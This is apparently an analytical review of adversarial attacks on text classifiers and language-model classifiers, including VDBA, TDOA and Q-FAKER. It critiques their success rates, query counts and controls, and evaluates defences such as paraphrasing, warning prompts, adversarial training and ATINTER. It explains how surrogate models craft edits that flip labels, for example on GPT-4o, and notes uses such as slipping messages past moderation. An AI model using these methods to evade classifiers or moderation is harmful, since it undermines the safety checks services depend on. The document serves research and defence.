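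The victim's vocabulary has 43,348 words, so the attacker queries only some of the most common ones and trains a surrogate to predict the other words' scores from their GloVe vectors. The attacker can then make real news look fake without further queries, by replacing words that score high for "real" with nearby words in GloVe that score high for "fake".

The table gives the surrogate's percentage accuracy on words outside its training data, then the percentage success rate of edits that replaced at most a fifth of a text's words. The attacks used surrogates trained on 1,000 words.

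| Victim's word vectors | 10 words | 100 words | 1,000 words | 10,000 words | Real news to fake | Fake news to real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, unchanged | 67.1 | 78.2 | 89.3 | 95.5 | 75.3 | 54.1 |
| GloVe, adjusted in training | 59.9 | 61.5 | 62.4 | 73.2 | 89.3 | 70.5 |
| Random at the start | 51.9 | 52.2 | 52.5 | 56.6 | – | – |

With 1,000 words, the surrogate for the unchanged vectors was 27 percentage points more accurate than the one for the adjusted vectors, but its edits succeeded 14 to 16 points less often. The victims differ, and the one with adjusted vectors may depend more on single words, so this doesn't mean that a worse surrogate finds better edits. The accuracy figures also count every unseen word equally and leave out the common words that the attacker queried directly, which make up most of a typical text.

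The bottom row shows how much the usefulness of a small dataset depends on pretraining. When the victim did not start from GloVe, the surrogate was still close to chance after training on 1,000 scored words, but ten words gave a better result when the victim and attacker used the same vectors.

Some of the edits would puzzle a reader. In one negative film review, "terrible plot" became "unspeakable assassination".

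### VDBA with five victim texts

*No Query, No Access* tested VDBA with surrogates trained on 5, 10, 20 or 40 victim texts instead of the full 2,210 from SST5 or 2,000 from Emotion. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| Victim texts for training | Emotion, RoBERTa | Emotion, DistilBERT | Emotion similarity | SST5, RoBERTa | SST5, DistilBERT | SST5 similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
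| 5 | 27.55 | 27.35 | 0.929 | 36.53 | 45.27 | 0.903 |
| 10 | 29.75 | 30.00 | 0.923 | 37.66 | 46.36 | 0.906 |
| 20 | 30.15 | 29.30 | 0.923 | 37.51 | 46.06 | 0.902 |
| 40 | 33.25 | 33.30 | 0.916 | 38.51 | 46.61 | 0.905 |
| All | 42.05 | 43.15 | 0.949 | 45.03 | 52.08 | 0.950 |

Surrogates trained on five texts gave 63% to 87% of the success rate achieved with the full set. Attacking only those five texts would give an ASR that is a multiple of 20%, so a rate of 27.55% means that the attack targeted many more, probably all 2,000 from Emotion, which would make 551 successes. The surrogates therefore lost VDBA's usual advantage of training on the texts they help to attack.

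The paper reports one figure per cell, with no spread over different choices of the five texts. It notes that results fluctuate with so few texts, so the small rises and falls between 5 and 20 texts probably mean little.

Larger edits hide part of the drop in success rate caused by having less data. With forty texts, the ASR on Emotion was about 33% at a similarity of 0.916. VDBA with all the texts and a fourth level of surrogates reached ASRs of 57.85% and 61.60% at nearly the same similarity, 0.913. The fourth level also adds surrogates to choose from, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to data. Still, at equal similarity, the amount of data appears to matter much more than the table suggests.

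### What a classifier can learn from five texts

Five auxiliary texts are too few for VDBA's full hierarchy. K-means might first divide them into groups of three and two, and further splits soon leave single texts. Five texts can be split only four times in total, so at most four surrogates can have examples of both their classes, whereas the full attack trains eight, according to the paper. Some of the four would learn from just two texts, one per class.

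The surrogates also get very little training. VDBA trains them for two passes over the data in batches of 32. If those settings applied here, a surrogate with 5, 10 or 20 texts received two parameter updates, one with 40 texts received four, and the first surrogate for all of SST5 received 140. The ASR follows roughly the same pattern, nearly flat up to 20 texts and somewhat higher at 40. AdamW, the training algorithm, moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate in each of its first steps, so two updates at VDBA's rate of 0.00005 would change a parameter by about 0.0001. Two updates are very few for learning to distinguish groups of texts, although small changes to millions of parameters can add up.

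VDBA's requirement that an edit lower the surrogate's probability by at least 0.35 is also puzzling. A barely trained classifier usually gives both classes a probability near 0.5, so an edit would have to lower that probability from, say, 0.55 to 0.20. If few edits could do that, VDBA would have had little to submit. Either the surrogates learned more than the number of updates suggests, or the experiment used other settings or a looser rule. The paper doesn't explain which.

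Two controls would show what the five texts contribute. The first would run the same five search methods on a surrogate with the same starting parameters and no further training. If this also fooled the victims about 27% of the time on Emotion, the training would have added nothing. The second would replace words at random until the texts were as dissimilar from the originals as VDBA's edits. If random edits did much worse than an untrained surrogate, the surrogate's pretrained parameters, if it has any, could be guiding the search without help from the clusters. *No Query, No Access* reports neither control.

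### Image attacks with few examples or none

In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) attacked image classifiers using surrogates trained on a few dozen images, without querying the victim or using its training set. The best of their three training methods was prototypical reconstruction, in which the surrogate learns to turn each image into a representative image of its class. Their attack reduced the accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition system to 15.40%, about as low as an attack using a pretrained face-recognition model did.

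Reconstruction provides more training information per example than classification, because a target image specifies the value of every pixel, while a two-class label only picks one of two groups. VDBA's surrogates learn only from cluster numbers, so five texts provide even less information than five images would under Li and colleagues' method.

VDBA lacks a comparison with edits made without a surrogate, but such a comparison exists for images. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) changed images without training any surrogate. The attack fooled ten well-known classifiers 98.13% of the time on average and beat the best earlier attacks in the same setting by 29.39%, so surrogates were unnecessary in that case. Text has no exact counterpart to these image changes, but the result is a good reason to compare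 surrogate-based attacks on text with edits made without a surrogate.

According to Suya and colleagues, attacks on image models do better when the attacker's data partly overlap with the victim's than when there is no overlap, and removing a high overlap can greatly reduce success. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks with Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards and colleagues, 2021) also studies this overlap. Wang and colleagues cite *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (Sun and colleagues, 2022) as another precedent for training surrogates on auxiliary data. Suya and colleagues also found that the image literature lacks studies of how the amount of data affects success. One paper they discuss showed that its attack did much worse with less data, but did not report the point at which the attack became no better than chance.

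### Random and systematic label errors

Wrong labels do less harm if they are random. Let p be the true probability that a text like x is positive, and suppose that each label in the auxiliary data is wrong with probability ε. The probability that x carries the label "positive" is then

q = (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · p

If ε is below 0.5, q is above 0.5 exactly when p is. With enough texts, a surrogate can therefore learn the right boundary from labels that are wrong 20% of the time. It only becomes less confident, so a review with p = 0.94 gets q = 0.76.

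The lower confidence can still disrupt a search that uses probability thresholds. A surrogate that had learned q exactly would give only probabilities between ε and 1 − ε. With a third of the labels wrong, that range is 0.33 to 0.67, so no edit could lower the probability by the 0.35 that VDBA requires, even if the surrogate's boundary were perfect.

Random labelling errors don't average out when there are few texts. If each of five labels has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 67%, and each wrong label makes up a fifth of the training set.

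Clustering errors are systematic. In the earlier example, K-means put "Not dull for a second" among the complaints because of its position, and it would probably do the same with other reviews that deny being dull, so clustering more data would repeat the error. The worst error rate for a two-class attack is 50%, which happens when the clusters separate film reviews from appliance reviews and each contains as much praise as complaint. An error rate of 100% would not harm an untargeted attack, because only the names of the two groups would be swapped.

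*No Query, No Access* acknowledges that its pseudo-labels are not fully accurate but doesn't give an error rate, and Wang and colleagues don't give one for TDOA. Both could have calculated it, because SST5 and Emotion come with human labels. Neither paper tests what happens when a known share of the surrogate's labels is changed and the rest of the attack stays the same.

The closest evidence on mislabelled data comes from He and colleagues, who tested adding noise to the victim's answers as a defence. The strongest noise reduced the Trustpilot surrogate's accuracy only slightly, but it reduced the transfer of the surrogate's edits to the victim by about two-fifths. However, the noise also affects the victim's probabilities, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wrong labels.

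### Surrogates trained on outside texts

*No Query, No Access* also describes a "one-shot" attack, in which the attacker inspects a single victim text, notices that it expresses a sentiment, and collects a dataset of other texts that do. The name is misleading because the attack still needs many texts, since K-means can't divide one text into groups. The experiments used GoEmotions (43,410 training comments) and Rotten Tomatoes (8,530 training sentences from film reviews), but the paper does not state how many of these the surrogates were trained on.

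| Victim texts | Auxiliary texts | ASR, RoBERTa (%) | ASR, DistilBERT (%) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST5 | GoEmotions | 39.46 | 50.36 | 0.911 |
| SST5 | Rotten Tomatoes | 40.00 | 49.82 | 0.909 |
| SST5 | SST5 | 45.03 | 52.08 | 0.950 |
| Emotion | GoEmotions | 30.15 | 33.60 | 0.932 |
| Emotion | Rotten Tomatoes | 31.05 | 32.45 | 0.927 |
| Emotion | Emotion | 42.05 | 43.15 | 0.949 |

Outside texts lowered the ASR by 2 to 6 points on SST5 and by 10 to 12 on Emotion, and similarity fell in every case. Using a whole outside dataset instead of five victim texts raised the ASR by only 3 to 6 points.

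The choice of auxiliary dataset hardly affected VDBA's results, although it should have mattered a lot on SST5. SST's sentences come from the Rotten Tomatoes collection, so that dataset is not really off-domain and may contain some of the victim texts. It still gave almost the same results as online comments labelled with emotions. In model extraction, by contrast, the source of the queries could determine whether the copy of a ten-topic classifier was any good. VDBA may cope well with domain shift, or its surrogates may learn little from any dataset, as the small effect of replacing the embeddings suggested.

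### Trigger phrases between film-review datasets

The effect of domain shift is easier to isolate in a study with well-trained surrogates. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) put the same phrase, called a trigger, in front of every text of a class and left the original words unchanged. One trigger for positive film reviews was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down". They banned words that express sentiment so that a trigger wouldn't simply change the opinion in the text.

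A pretrained generator turns a vector of random numbers n into a phrase. The attack repeatedly adjusts the vector:

n_new = Π(n + η · ∇ₙL)

L is the classifier's average loss on texts that begin with the trigger, and η is the step size. Π pulls the vector back whenever it moves more than 10 units from its starting point, because vectors far from that point tend to produce nonsense. Song and colleagues ran 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting points. They chose the final trigger by combining the classifier's accuracy with a measure of how natural the phrase was.

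They then trained one recurrent network on SST and another of the same design on IMDB, made triggers on one, and tested them on the other. The table shows how many percentage points the tested model's accuracy fell. For comparison, the first row shows eight-word triggers tested on the same model they were made on.

| Triggers made on | Tested on | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
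| SST | SST | 62.05 | 74.02 |
| SST | IMDB | 28.85 | 18.13 |
| IMDB | SST | 33.67 | 30.05 |

Triggers from the IMDB model did about half as much damage to the SST model as its own triggers did. Changing the dataset weakened the triggers about as much as changing the architecture. When Song and colleagues kept the dataset and swapped the recurrent network for BERT, or the reverse, the triggers lowered performance by 13.91 to 51.19 points.

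Triggers may have worked less well on IMDB than on SST because IMDB reviews are much longer than SST's single sentences, so a few added words make up a smaller share of the text. Both datasets consist of movie reviews, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well the attack would work for someone who has only appliance reviews.

Rare words may help an edit to transfer, but they are evidently not essential. Song and colleagues' triggers used much more common words than those of an earlier attack and still fooled models trained on another dataset. In the earlier attack, which they used for comparison, the words of one trigger appeared 14 times on average in the training data, compared with 6,700 times for words in ordinary SST texts.

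### Whether victims with many classes are easier to fool

VDBA's success rate with SST5 sentences was 85.68% against the classifier with 28 emotions but only 19.37% against the question classifier. The number of classes may be one reason. An untargeted attack only has to make some other class score higher than the original one, and with many classes, it is more likely that one already scores close to the original.

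Suppose a two-class model gives a review 0.90 for "negative" and 0.10 for "positive". The log of their ratio is 2.20, and an edit has to reduce it below 0 to change the label. A model with 28 emotions might give 0.30 to "disappointment", 0.25 to "annoyance" and the rest to other emotions, so the log ratio of its top two labels is only 0.18. An edit that lowers either log ratio by 0.3 would change only the emotion model's label.

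The other results in *No Query, No Access* show no such effect for small numbers of classes. When VDBA attacked RoBERTa classifiers with texts from their own domains, the ASR was 41.51% with the four topics of AG News, 45.03% with the five grades of SST5, 42.05% with the six classes of Emotion and 43.60% with the six classes of TREC6. TREC6 classifiers therefore aren't unusually hard to fool with real questions, although they changed their answers on only 19.37% of film-review sentences. They may have treated all the film sentences as clear cases of the same question type.

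TDOA's results are also evidence against a simple rule about the number of classes. TDOA also edited SST5 sentences to attack a RoBERTa model trained on GoEmotions, and one edited version of each sentence removed only 29.34% of the original labels. That model could return several labels per text, so this rate is only roughly comparable with the earlier one.

A targeted attack can be harder when the classifier has more classes. Pal and Tople attacked classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into 6 or 20 topics, and report average success rates of 75% and 41%, respectively. Part of that gap arises because the 6-topic attack could choose replacements from each word's 300 nearest neighbours in GloVe, while the 20-topic attack could choose from only 200. With 200 in both cases, the averages are 68% and 41%.

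Success depended heavily on the target class. With 200 neighbours, Pal and Tople moved general politics posts into the group on Middle East politics every time, and into the group on gun politics 84% of the time, but almost never into groups on computers. Moving posts to Middle East politics required replacing only about 4% of the words. Having 20 classes makes the average targeted attack fail, but it can also make an untargeted attack easy, because an untargeted attacker needs only the easiest move.

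Someone with VDBA's outputs could test this explanation without running a new attack, by grouping the 28 emotions into positive, negative and neutral and counting only the edits that change the group. The new rate could not exceed 85.68%, because every edit that changes the group also changes the emotion. If it fell to about 45%, the closeness of the many emotions would explain most of the difference from the SST5 classifier. If it stayed near 85%, the victim model would be unstable on film reviews for some other reason.

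### Why a closer surrogate did worse

TDOA's clustered surrogate did better than other surrogates that should have been closer to the victims by most measures. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with GoEmotions classifiers, which had the same classes as the victims and much more training data than its 50 texts, attack success fell by 26.15% on average. Replacing it with Claude in attacks on the GPT models lowered success by 22.95%.

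These drops are probably in percentage points, which would mean that the rate at which labels disappeared fell from about 41% to 15%, and the ASR from about 43% to 21%. If they are relative changes, the new rates would be about 30% and 33%.

The size of the edits is one uncontrolled difference. Wang and colleagues call the accompanying 0.01 rise in similarity modest, but TDOA's average similarity was already about 0.97, so a rise to 0.98 cuts the distance from the original text by about a third. The closer surrogates may therefore have done worse partly because their searches stopped sooner, when the predicted label switched between neighbouring emotions such as "joy" and "excitement".

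TDOA's search for the farthest label may also work poorly with fine-grained classes, because it relies on an average embedding for each label. Fifty texts spread over 28 labels give fewer than two per label on average, and some labels may have none, so one unusual text could determine which label is farthest. With three clusters, each average covers about 17 texts. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they chose the farthest label for the ready-made surrogates.

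The clustered surrogate had two further advantages. It was trained on texts from the collection under attack, and its clusters reflected the victim's outputs for those texts. The ready-made classifiers were trained on GoEmotions comments but not on the film reviews or Twitter messages they were used to help edit. The experiment changed both how close the surrogate's training data were to the victim's training data and how close they were to the victim texts, so it cannot separate the two effects.

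Yuan and colleagues found that attacks usually transferred best between models of the same type trained on the same data, so it would be wrong to conclude that resemblance to the victim harms an attack. A fairer test would keep the GoEmotions surrogates, sum their 28 probabilities into three groups, and continue each search until the leading group changed or the edit became as large as TDOA's. If these surrogates then matched the clustered surrogate, TDOA's advantage would come from its coarse labels and later stopping point. If they still did worse, the 50 victim texts and the victim's outputs would be the more likely source of its success.

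## How reliable the success rates are, and what defences do to them

Researchers usually compare surrogate attacks with attacks that query the victim model directly. Most also limit how many queries the direct attacks may make per text, and this limit can determine which attack performs better.

### How a query cap changes the ranking

*Q-FAKER* limits competing attacks to ten queries per text. TextFooler and PWWS use about one query per word to rank the words before replacing any, so on a 300-word e-mail they run out of queries after ranking about ten. Both scored 0.0% on both spam datasets. They would have scored about the same against any victim model, so these results don't show how well they attack spam filters.

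Even on HSOL, where posts average 14 words, TextFooler fooled the BERT victim on only 0.2% of texts. With unlimited queries to BERT, its edited HSOL posts fooled a network TextFooler had never queried 37% of the time. *Q-FAKER* also tests budgets of up to 20 queries, but the average text is longer than 20 words in seven of its eight datasets.

*No Query, No Access* caps queries at 35 per text. After ranking the words in a 20-word sentence, an attack has about 14 queries left for trying synonyms. Without a cap, TextFooler averaged more than 160 queries per text when it attacked BERT on film reviews of that length.

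Wang and colleagues later tested several of the same competing methods on SST5 classifiers for the TDOA paper. Some averaged well over 35 queries per text, so the 35-query cap evidently did not apply. The table compares the two sets of results for DistilBERT victims. The query counts for the VDBA paper are its published totals divided by the 2,210 texts in SST5.

| Attack | Queries per text, VDBA paper | ASR, VDBA paper (%) | Queries per text, TDOA paper | ASR, TDOA paper (%) |
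|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 31.5 | 30.36 | 40.3 | 79.1 |
| BAE | 21.4 | 42.71 | 24.3 | 52.5 |
| CT-GAT | 20.9 | 29.37 | 26.3 | 42.3 |
| FD | 12.6 | 25.20 | 68.1 | 40.5 |
| HQA | 29.3 | 46.11 | 34.2 | 37.5 |

VDBA's attack success rate (ASR) against DistilBERT was 52.08%, higher than that of any rival with capped queries. In the TDOA paper, BAE did about as well, and TextBugger, which both misspells and replaces words, did far better. The cap can't explain every difference, because HQA did worse with more queries and the two papers may have used different DistilBERT classifiers. But VDBA led its best capped rival by only 2.6 to 6 percentage points across its four main tests, and a somewhat higher cap could easily have reversed that.

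FD's results also suggest that the cap held the rival attacks back. FD chooses synonyms using the gradients of the model it attacks, so it should work best with direct access to the victim. But when VDBA ran FD alone on its surrogates, with no access to the victim, the ASR was higher than the direct attack's in all four tests. Against DistilBERT on SST5, for example, it was 31.27%, compared with 25.20% for the direct attack. The surrogate version could choose among edits from several models and made larger edits, but an attacker with the victim's gradients could have done both too.

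Some of the figures reported for competing attacks also look like copying errors. In *No Query, No Access*, FD, HotFlip and TextBugger score 22.30%, 29.00% and 20.85% against RoBERTa on SST5, and the same three rates against DistilBERT on Emotion. In the TDOA paper, HQA's success rate, similarity and query count against GPT-4.1 are identical on the two datasets. None of these attacks was the strongest competitor in its test, so correcting the figures might not change the ranking, but the apparent errors make small differences between attacks harder to trust.

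### Counting all of TDOA's queries

TDOA's count of one query per text leaves out the 50 queries that label its auxiliary data. If an attacker wants to change N texts and submits v versions of each, the full cost per successful text is

queries per success = (50 + v · N) / (N · ASR)

The next table applies this to GPT-4o on the Emotion dataset, using the success rates and query counts that Wang and colleagues report. CE Attack and Emoji Attack require no training, so their figures don't depend on N.

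| Attack | ASR (%) | 5 texts | 10 texts | 50 texts | 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDOA, one version | 40.8 | 27.0 | 14.7 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| TDOA, five versions | 63.7 | 23.5 | 15.7 | 9.4 | 7.9 |
| Emoji Attack | 49.9 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| CE Attack | 58.0 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 |

Emoji Attack needs the fewest queries in total for an attacker with up to eight texts, and TDOA needs fewer for nine or more. TDOA's "one query" counts only the last step of its attack.

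The five-version score assumes that failed attempts don't hurt the attacker. Someone trying to get a message past a moderation system might have to post up to five variants of it, and the rejected ones could draw attention to the account. CE Attack gets only one final text in this comparison. Running it several times from different starting points, and counting any success, would make its score comparable to that of TDOA with five versions.

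Query counts also exclude the work an attacker does locally. VDBA runs five search methods on eight surrogates, with the same settings as the competing attacks. If those settings include the limit of 35 model calls, VDBA can make up to 5 × 8 × 35 = 1,400 calls to its surrogates per text, while each competing attack can make 35. An attacker may reasonably prefer local calls because nobody can detect or charge for them, but part of VDBA's lead may come from searching longer.

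### Stronger baselines

Suya and colleagues showed how misleading an uneven comparison can be when they re-examined ODS-RGF, an attack on image classifiers that uses surrogate models to choose which changes to try on the victim. The original evaluation had found ODS-RGF better than Square Attack, which searches at random without surrogates.

Suya and colleagues combined Square Attack with the same four surrogates. Their version, Hybrid-Square, first uses the surrogates to make adversarial images and submits them to the target model, then runs Square Attack only on the images that fail to transfer.

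| Attack | Success rate (%) | Average queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100 | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7 | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | 100 | 117 |

Hybrid-Square used less than a tenth of ODS-RGF's queries and never failed, which overturned the claim that ODS-RGF was the better attack. If the images that failed to transfer took as many queries as an average image, they can only have been about 5% of all images. So most of the improvement came from submitting the surrogates' images before trying anything more complicated.

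Limits on local computation had a similar effect. Researchers often compare transfer attacks on images after a fixed number of search steps, but a step takes longer in some attacks than in others. When Suya and colleagues gave each attack the same amount of time, MIDI-FGSM overtook SMI-FGSM because it ran nearly twice as fast. Its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran long enough.

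In experiments on images, success on the victim also kept rising long after the attacks had fooled all the local surrogates. This suggests that the first change in a surrogate's label is a poor stopping point. Running longer did not always help, however, as success against a victim trained to resist attacks peaked after about ten steps.

The comparisons on language models have a similar weakness. *No Query, No Access* compares VDBA only with CT-GAT on these models, on the grounds that GPT-4o returns no gradients or probabilities. But HQA needs only hard labels, and the same paper uses it as a baseline elsewhere. In the TDOA paper, HQA fooled GPT-4o on 32.4% of Emotion texts and 36.3% of SST5 texts, with about seven queries per text, compared with 27.65% and 35.37% for VDBA in its own paper. The two papers use different prompts, so the small gap on SST5 means little. VDBA still has the advantage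 of making no queries, but whether its success rate is higher depends on which attack it is compared with.

A text version of Hybrid-Square would be easy to build. An attacker could submit TDOA's best version of each text and run CE Attack only on the 59.2% that fail. If those texts were no harder to attack than average, this would take about 1 + 0.592 × 16.9 = 11 queries per text against GPT-4o on Emotion, compared with 16.9 for CE Attack alone. Wang and colleagues did not test such a combination.

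### Whether edited texts keep their label

In all these rates, a change in the victim's answer counts as a success, whether or not the new answer is wrong. VDBA and TDOA use a similarity score to rule out edits that change the meaning, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the correct label stays the same.

Suppose that an embedding has a part of length a for everything unrelated to sentiment, such as subject and style, and a part of length s for sentiment. Reversing the sentiment changes (a, s) to (a, −s), so the similarity between the two texts is

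cos = (a² − s²) / (a² + s²)

If a is 10 and s is 1, a complete reversal still scores 99/101, or 0.98. TDOA's limit of 0.94 would rule out the reversal only if s were more than about 18% of a, and VDBA's limit of 0.85 only if s were more than about 28% of a. Real embeddings don't separate sentiment this neatly, but the same problem arises whenever the property that determines the label makes up a small part of the vector.

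An average similarity score can also hide lower scores among the successful edits, which are the ones that matter. If 60 failed edits score 0.99 and 40 successful ones score 0.89, the average is 0.95, the same as VDBA's on SST5. Neither paper reports the similarity of successful edits separately.

A small edit can remove something important from a text. In one example from *Q-FAKER*, BERT-Attack changes the name of the Enron executive Frevert to "frucg" and leaves most of the sentence intact. If the sentence was sensitive because it identified him, a detector that now classifies it as harmless may be correct.

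People can judge this better than an embedding model. In *Q-FAKER*'s human check, readers matched the dataset's labels almost as often for rewritten texts as for originals. This is encouraging, but the paper describes the 50 pairs from each dataset as a random selection and does not state that all of them had fooled the victim model. If the selection included failed attacks, only about 22 of the 50 pairs from FAS would be successful ones. Also, because the check compares overall accuracy, a rewrite that makes an ambiguous text clearer can cancel out one that changes the correct label.

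The readers rated the rewrites as slightly more natural than the originals on FAS, at 4.11 compared with 3.93 out of 5. Naturalness can help an attacker avoid suspicion, but a fluent rewrite can still change the meaning. In *Q-FAKER*'s comparisons, GPT-4o-mini preferred Q-FAKER to CT-GAT for preserving meaning in 95 of 166 cases. It had to pick one of the two texts even if both had changed the label, so this result doesn't establish that the rewrites preserved meaning either.

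A more useful figure would be

valid ASR = ASR × share of successful edits that readers still assign to the original class

If the ASR is 45% and readers would keep the original label for 70% of the successful edits, the valid ASR is 31.5%. The readers should also label unedited texts, without knowing which texts were edited, because they won't always agree with the dataset's labels, as *Q-FAKER*'s check showed. The VDBA and TDOA papers include no human check, so their valid ASRs are unknown.

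### Texts the victim already gets wrong

A victim that makes many errors on ordinary texts can also make an attack look stronger. Suppose a classifier labels 550 of 1,000 texts correctly, and an attack changes its answer on 20% of those 550 and on 40% of the 450 it got wrong. Misclassified texts often lie near a decision boundary, so a higher rate for them is plausible. The result depends on what the researchers count:

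| What counts as a success | Calculation | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer becomes wrong, out of texts first labelled correctly | 110 / 550 | 20 |
| Any change of answer, out of all texts | (110 + 180) / 1,000 | 29 |
| Wrong answer after the edit, out of all texts | at least (450 − 180 + 110) / 1,000 | at least 38 |

The middle row's successes even include edits that correct the victim model's mistakes. The rate in the last row would be 45% if the attacker changed nothing.

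*No Query, No Access* defines success as a change in the victim's answer, which rules out the last method, but it does not state whether it excludes texts that the victim misclassified before the attack. It probably includes them, because 16 of the 18 success rates it reports on Emotion correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 2,000, the size of the full test set. Neither VDBA's paper nor TDOA's reports the victims' accuracy before the attack. *Q-FAKER* does, and its BERT victims were 91.6% to 99.6% accurate, so initial errors could distort its results only slightly.

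Similar classes add to the problem. On SST5, an edit that moves a review from "very negative" to "negative" counts as a success just as much as one that moves it to "very positive", although people might also disagree about which negative grade fits. Reporting how many grades each successful edit moved a review would distinguish these cases.

### Controls that would isolate the surrogate's contribution

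Even if every edited text kept its true label, the attack success rate would not measure how much the surrogate contributed, because some victim classifiers change their prediction after almost any edit.

The simplest check is to submit harmless paraphrases, which people have confirmed to mean the same as the originals, and measure how often the victim changes its answer. For a language model, it would also help to submit the same text twice, since the model may give different answers to identical input. If b is the share of answers that change under harmless paraphrasing, and the attack changes all of those answers too, then its success rate on the remaining, more stable texts is

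(ASR − b) / (1 − b)

TDOA's one-version attack success rate against GPT-4o on the Emotion dataset is 40.8%. If GPT-4o changed its answer on 15% of harmless paraphrases, the adjusted rate would be 30%.

The two controls described earlier, random synonyms and a surrogate trained on shuffled cluster labels, would then show how much of the remaining effect comes from the real surrogate.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a victim model changes its answer on 10% of paraphrases, 22% of texts with random synonyms, 38% of texts edited with a shuffled surrogate and 45% of texts edited with the real one. The attack's success rate would be 45%, but the cluster labels would account for only 7 points of that. If the rate with the shuffled surrogate were 24% instead, the labels would account for 21 points. The published results for VDBA and TDOA fit either case, because the papers report none of these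 controls.

### Paraphrasing and warning prompts

Wang and colleagues tested two defences against TDOA that leave the victim model unchanged. In the first, self-reminder, the service adds text before and after the input to warn a language model that the input may be adversarial. In the second, GPT-4o paraphrases each text before the victim classifies it. The table gives the ASR in per cent with one edited version per text.

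| Texts | Victim model | No defence | Warning prompt | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | GPT-4o | 40.8 | 34.0 | 21.4 |
| Emotion | GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 45.6 | 36.0 |
| SST5 | GPT-4o | 32.0 | 28.5 | 26.5 |
| SST5 | GPT-4.1 | 50.8 | 46.6 | 44.3 |

The warnings lowered the ASR by only 3.5 to 6.8 percentage points. Self-reminders were originally a defence against jailbreaks, which try to get a language model to break its rules. A jailbreak prompt often contains instructions that a warned model can recognise and refuse, but a sentence such as "A plodding film with a dire script" contains no such instructions. It is unclear what the model should do differently after a warning.

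Paraphrasing worked better, especially on Emotion, where it nearly halved the ASR against GPT-4o. It also cut the share of labels that TDOA removed from the multi-label classifiers, by between a quarter and almost half. A paraphrase may replace "dire" with a more common word such as "terrible", which appears in many of the negative reviews the victim was trained on.

On SST5, paraphrasing lowered the ASR against the two language models by only 5.5 and 6.5 points. This may be because some of TDOA's edits make a review milder or harsher. A good paraphrase would keep that change, and a different grade would then be correct. The remaining successes may also include answers that the paraphrasing itself changed. Running the defence on unedited texts would show how often this happens and how much the defence harms ordinary users, but Wang and colleagues report neither.

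They also don't describe adapting TDOA to the defences, so these tests involve an attacker who doesn't know the defences are there. An attacker who did know could paraphrase their own candidate texts and discard any whose edits disappeared. The tests also cover only the one-version attack, and five versions would give the attacker more chances to find an edit that survives.

GPT-4o and the language models that VDBA attacked date from 2024, and GPT-4.1 dates from 2025. The success rates may be quite a bit higher or lower for later models, since GPT-4.1 was easier to fool than the older GPT-4o. The TDOA paper also names Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3 as victim models in additional experiments but gives no results for them.

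### Correcting texts, retraining the victim and detecting edits

*No Query, No Access* tests a preprocessing defence, similar to paraphrasing, that prompts a language model to correct suspicious text before it reaches the victim. According to the paper, this lowered VDBA's success rate significantly but did not stop the attack altogether.

The paper also tests adversarial training, in which the service's owner adds edited texts with their correct labels to the victim's training data. For a BERT victim, this lowered VDBA's ASR from 46.20% to 23.85% on Emotion and from 49.81% to 22.27% on SST5.

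The test favoured the defender, because the extra training texts came from BAE, FD, HotFlip, PSO and TextBugger, the same five search methods that VDBA uses. A real defender wouldn't know which methods to prepare for. An attacker who knew about the training could switch to others, such as Leap and HQA, which the seven-method version of VDBA already uses. *No Query, No Access* does not report an attack adapted to either defence or the retrained victim's accuracy on unedited texts.

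A service could also try to detect edited texts and reject them. *Q-FAKER* tests a detector that looks for suspicious variations in the victim's raw class scores. On one disinformation dataset, the detector's F1 score, which is lowered by both missed attacks and false alarms, was 82.1% for BERT-Attack but only 51.8% for Q-FAKER. The detector did almost as badly on TextFooler (55.0%) and CT-GAT (54.2%), so the low score for Q-FAKER is weak evidence that its fluent text is unusually hard to detect. None of the four attacks was adapted to evade the detector.

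### Teaching a model to undo edits

Paraphrasing aims to keep a text's meaning and removes an attacker's edits only by chance. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained a model called ATINTER to restore the original text. ATINTER processes text before it reaches the classifier, so the classifier needs no retraining.

To make the training data, they ran TextFooler on every text in a dataset's training set and kept each intermediate version. An attack that replaces k words produces a sequence

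x → x̂₁ → x̂₂ → … → x̂ₖ

in which every step lowers the classifier's probability for the correct class. ATINTER, which starts from the pretrained T5 model, learns a function T that satisfies two conditions as closely as possible:

T(x̂ᵢ) = x for every i from 1 to k

T(x) = x

The first trains it to undo partial edits as well as finished ones. For example, it would learn to turn both "A plodding film with an awful script" and "A plodding film with a dire script" back into "A tedious film with an awful script". The second trains it to leave ordinary texts alone, which a general paraphraser is not trained to do.

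Gupta and colleagues tested ATINTER on four datasets against five attacks: TextFooler, PWWS, BAE, TextBugger and DeepWordBug, which misspells words. They measured adversarial accuracy, which they define as 100% minus the ASR. On SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, ATINTER had an adversarial accuracy more than 4% higher than the best existing defence. ATINTER reduced accuracy on unedited texts by 0.5%, while the other defence reduced it by 2.5%.

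Accuracy on unedited texts matters because a useless classifier can be very hard to attack. One that always answered "negative" would have an ASR of zero because its answer would never change. Similarly, on MNLI, the defence SampleShielder, which classifies random parts of the input, had the best adversarial accuracy but was barely better than guessing on unedited texts.

ATINTER also helped classifiers it had not been trained to protect. A version trained on edited film reviews improved the adversarial accuracy of a news classifier by more than 10%. It must therefore have learned something about the edits themselves, such as odd synonyms, and not only about the language of film reviews.

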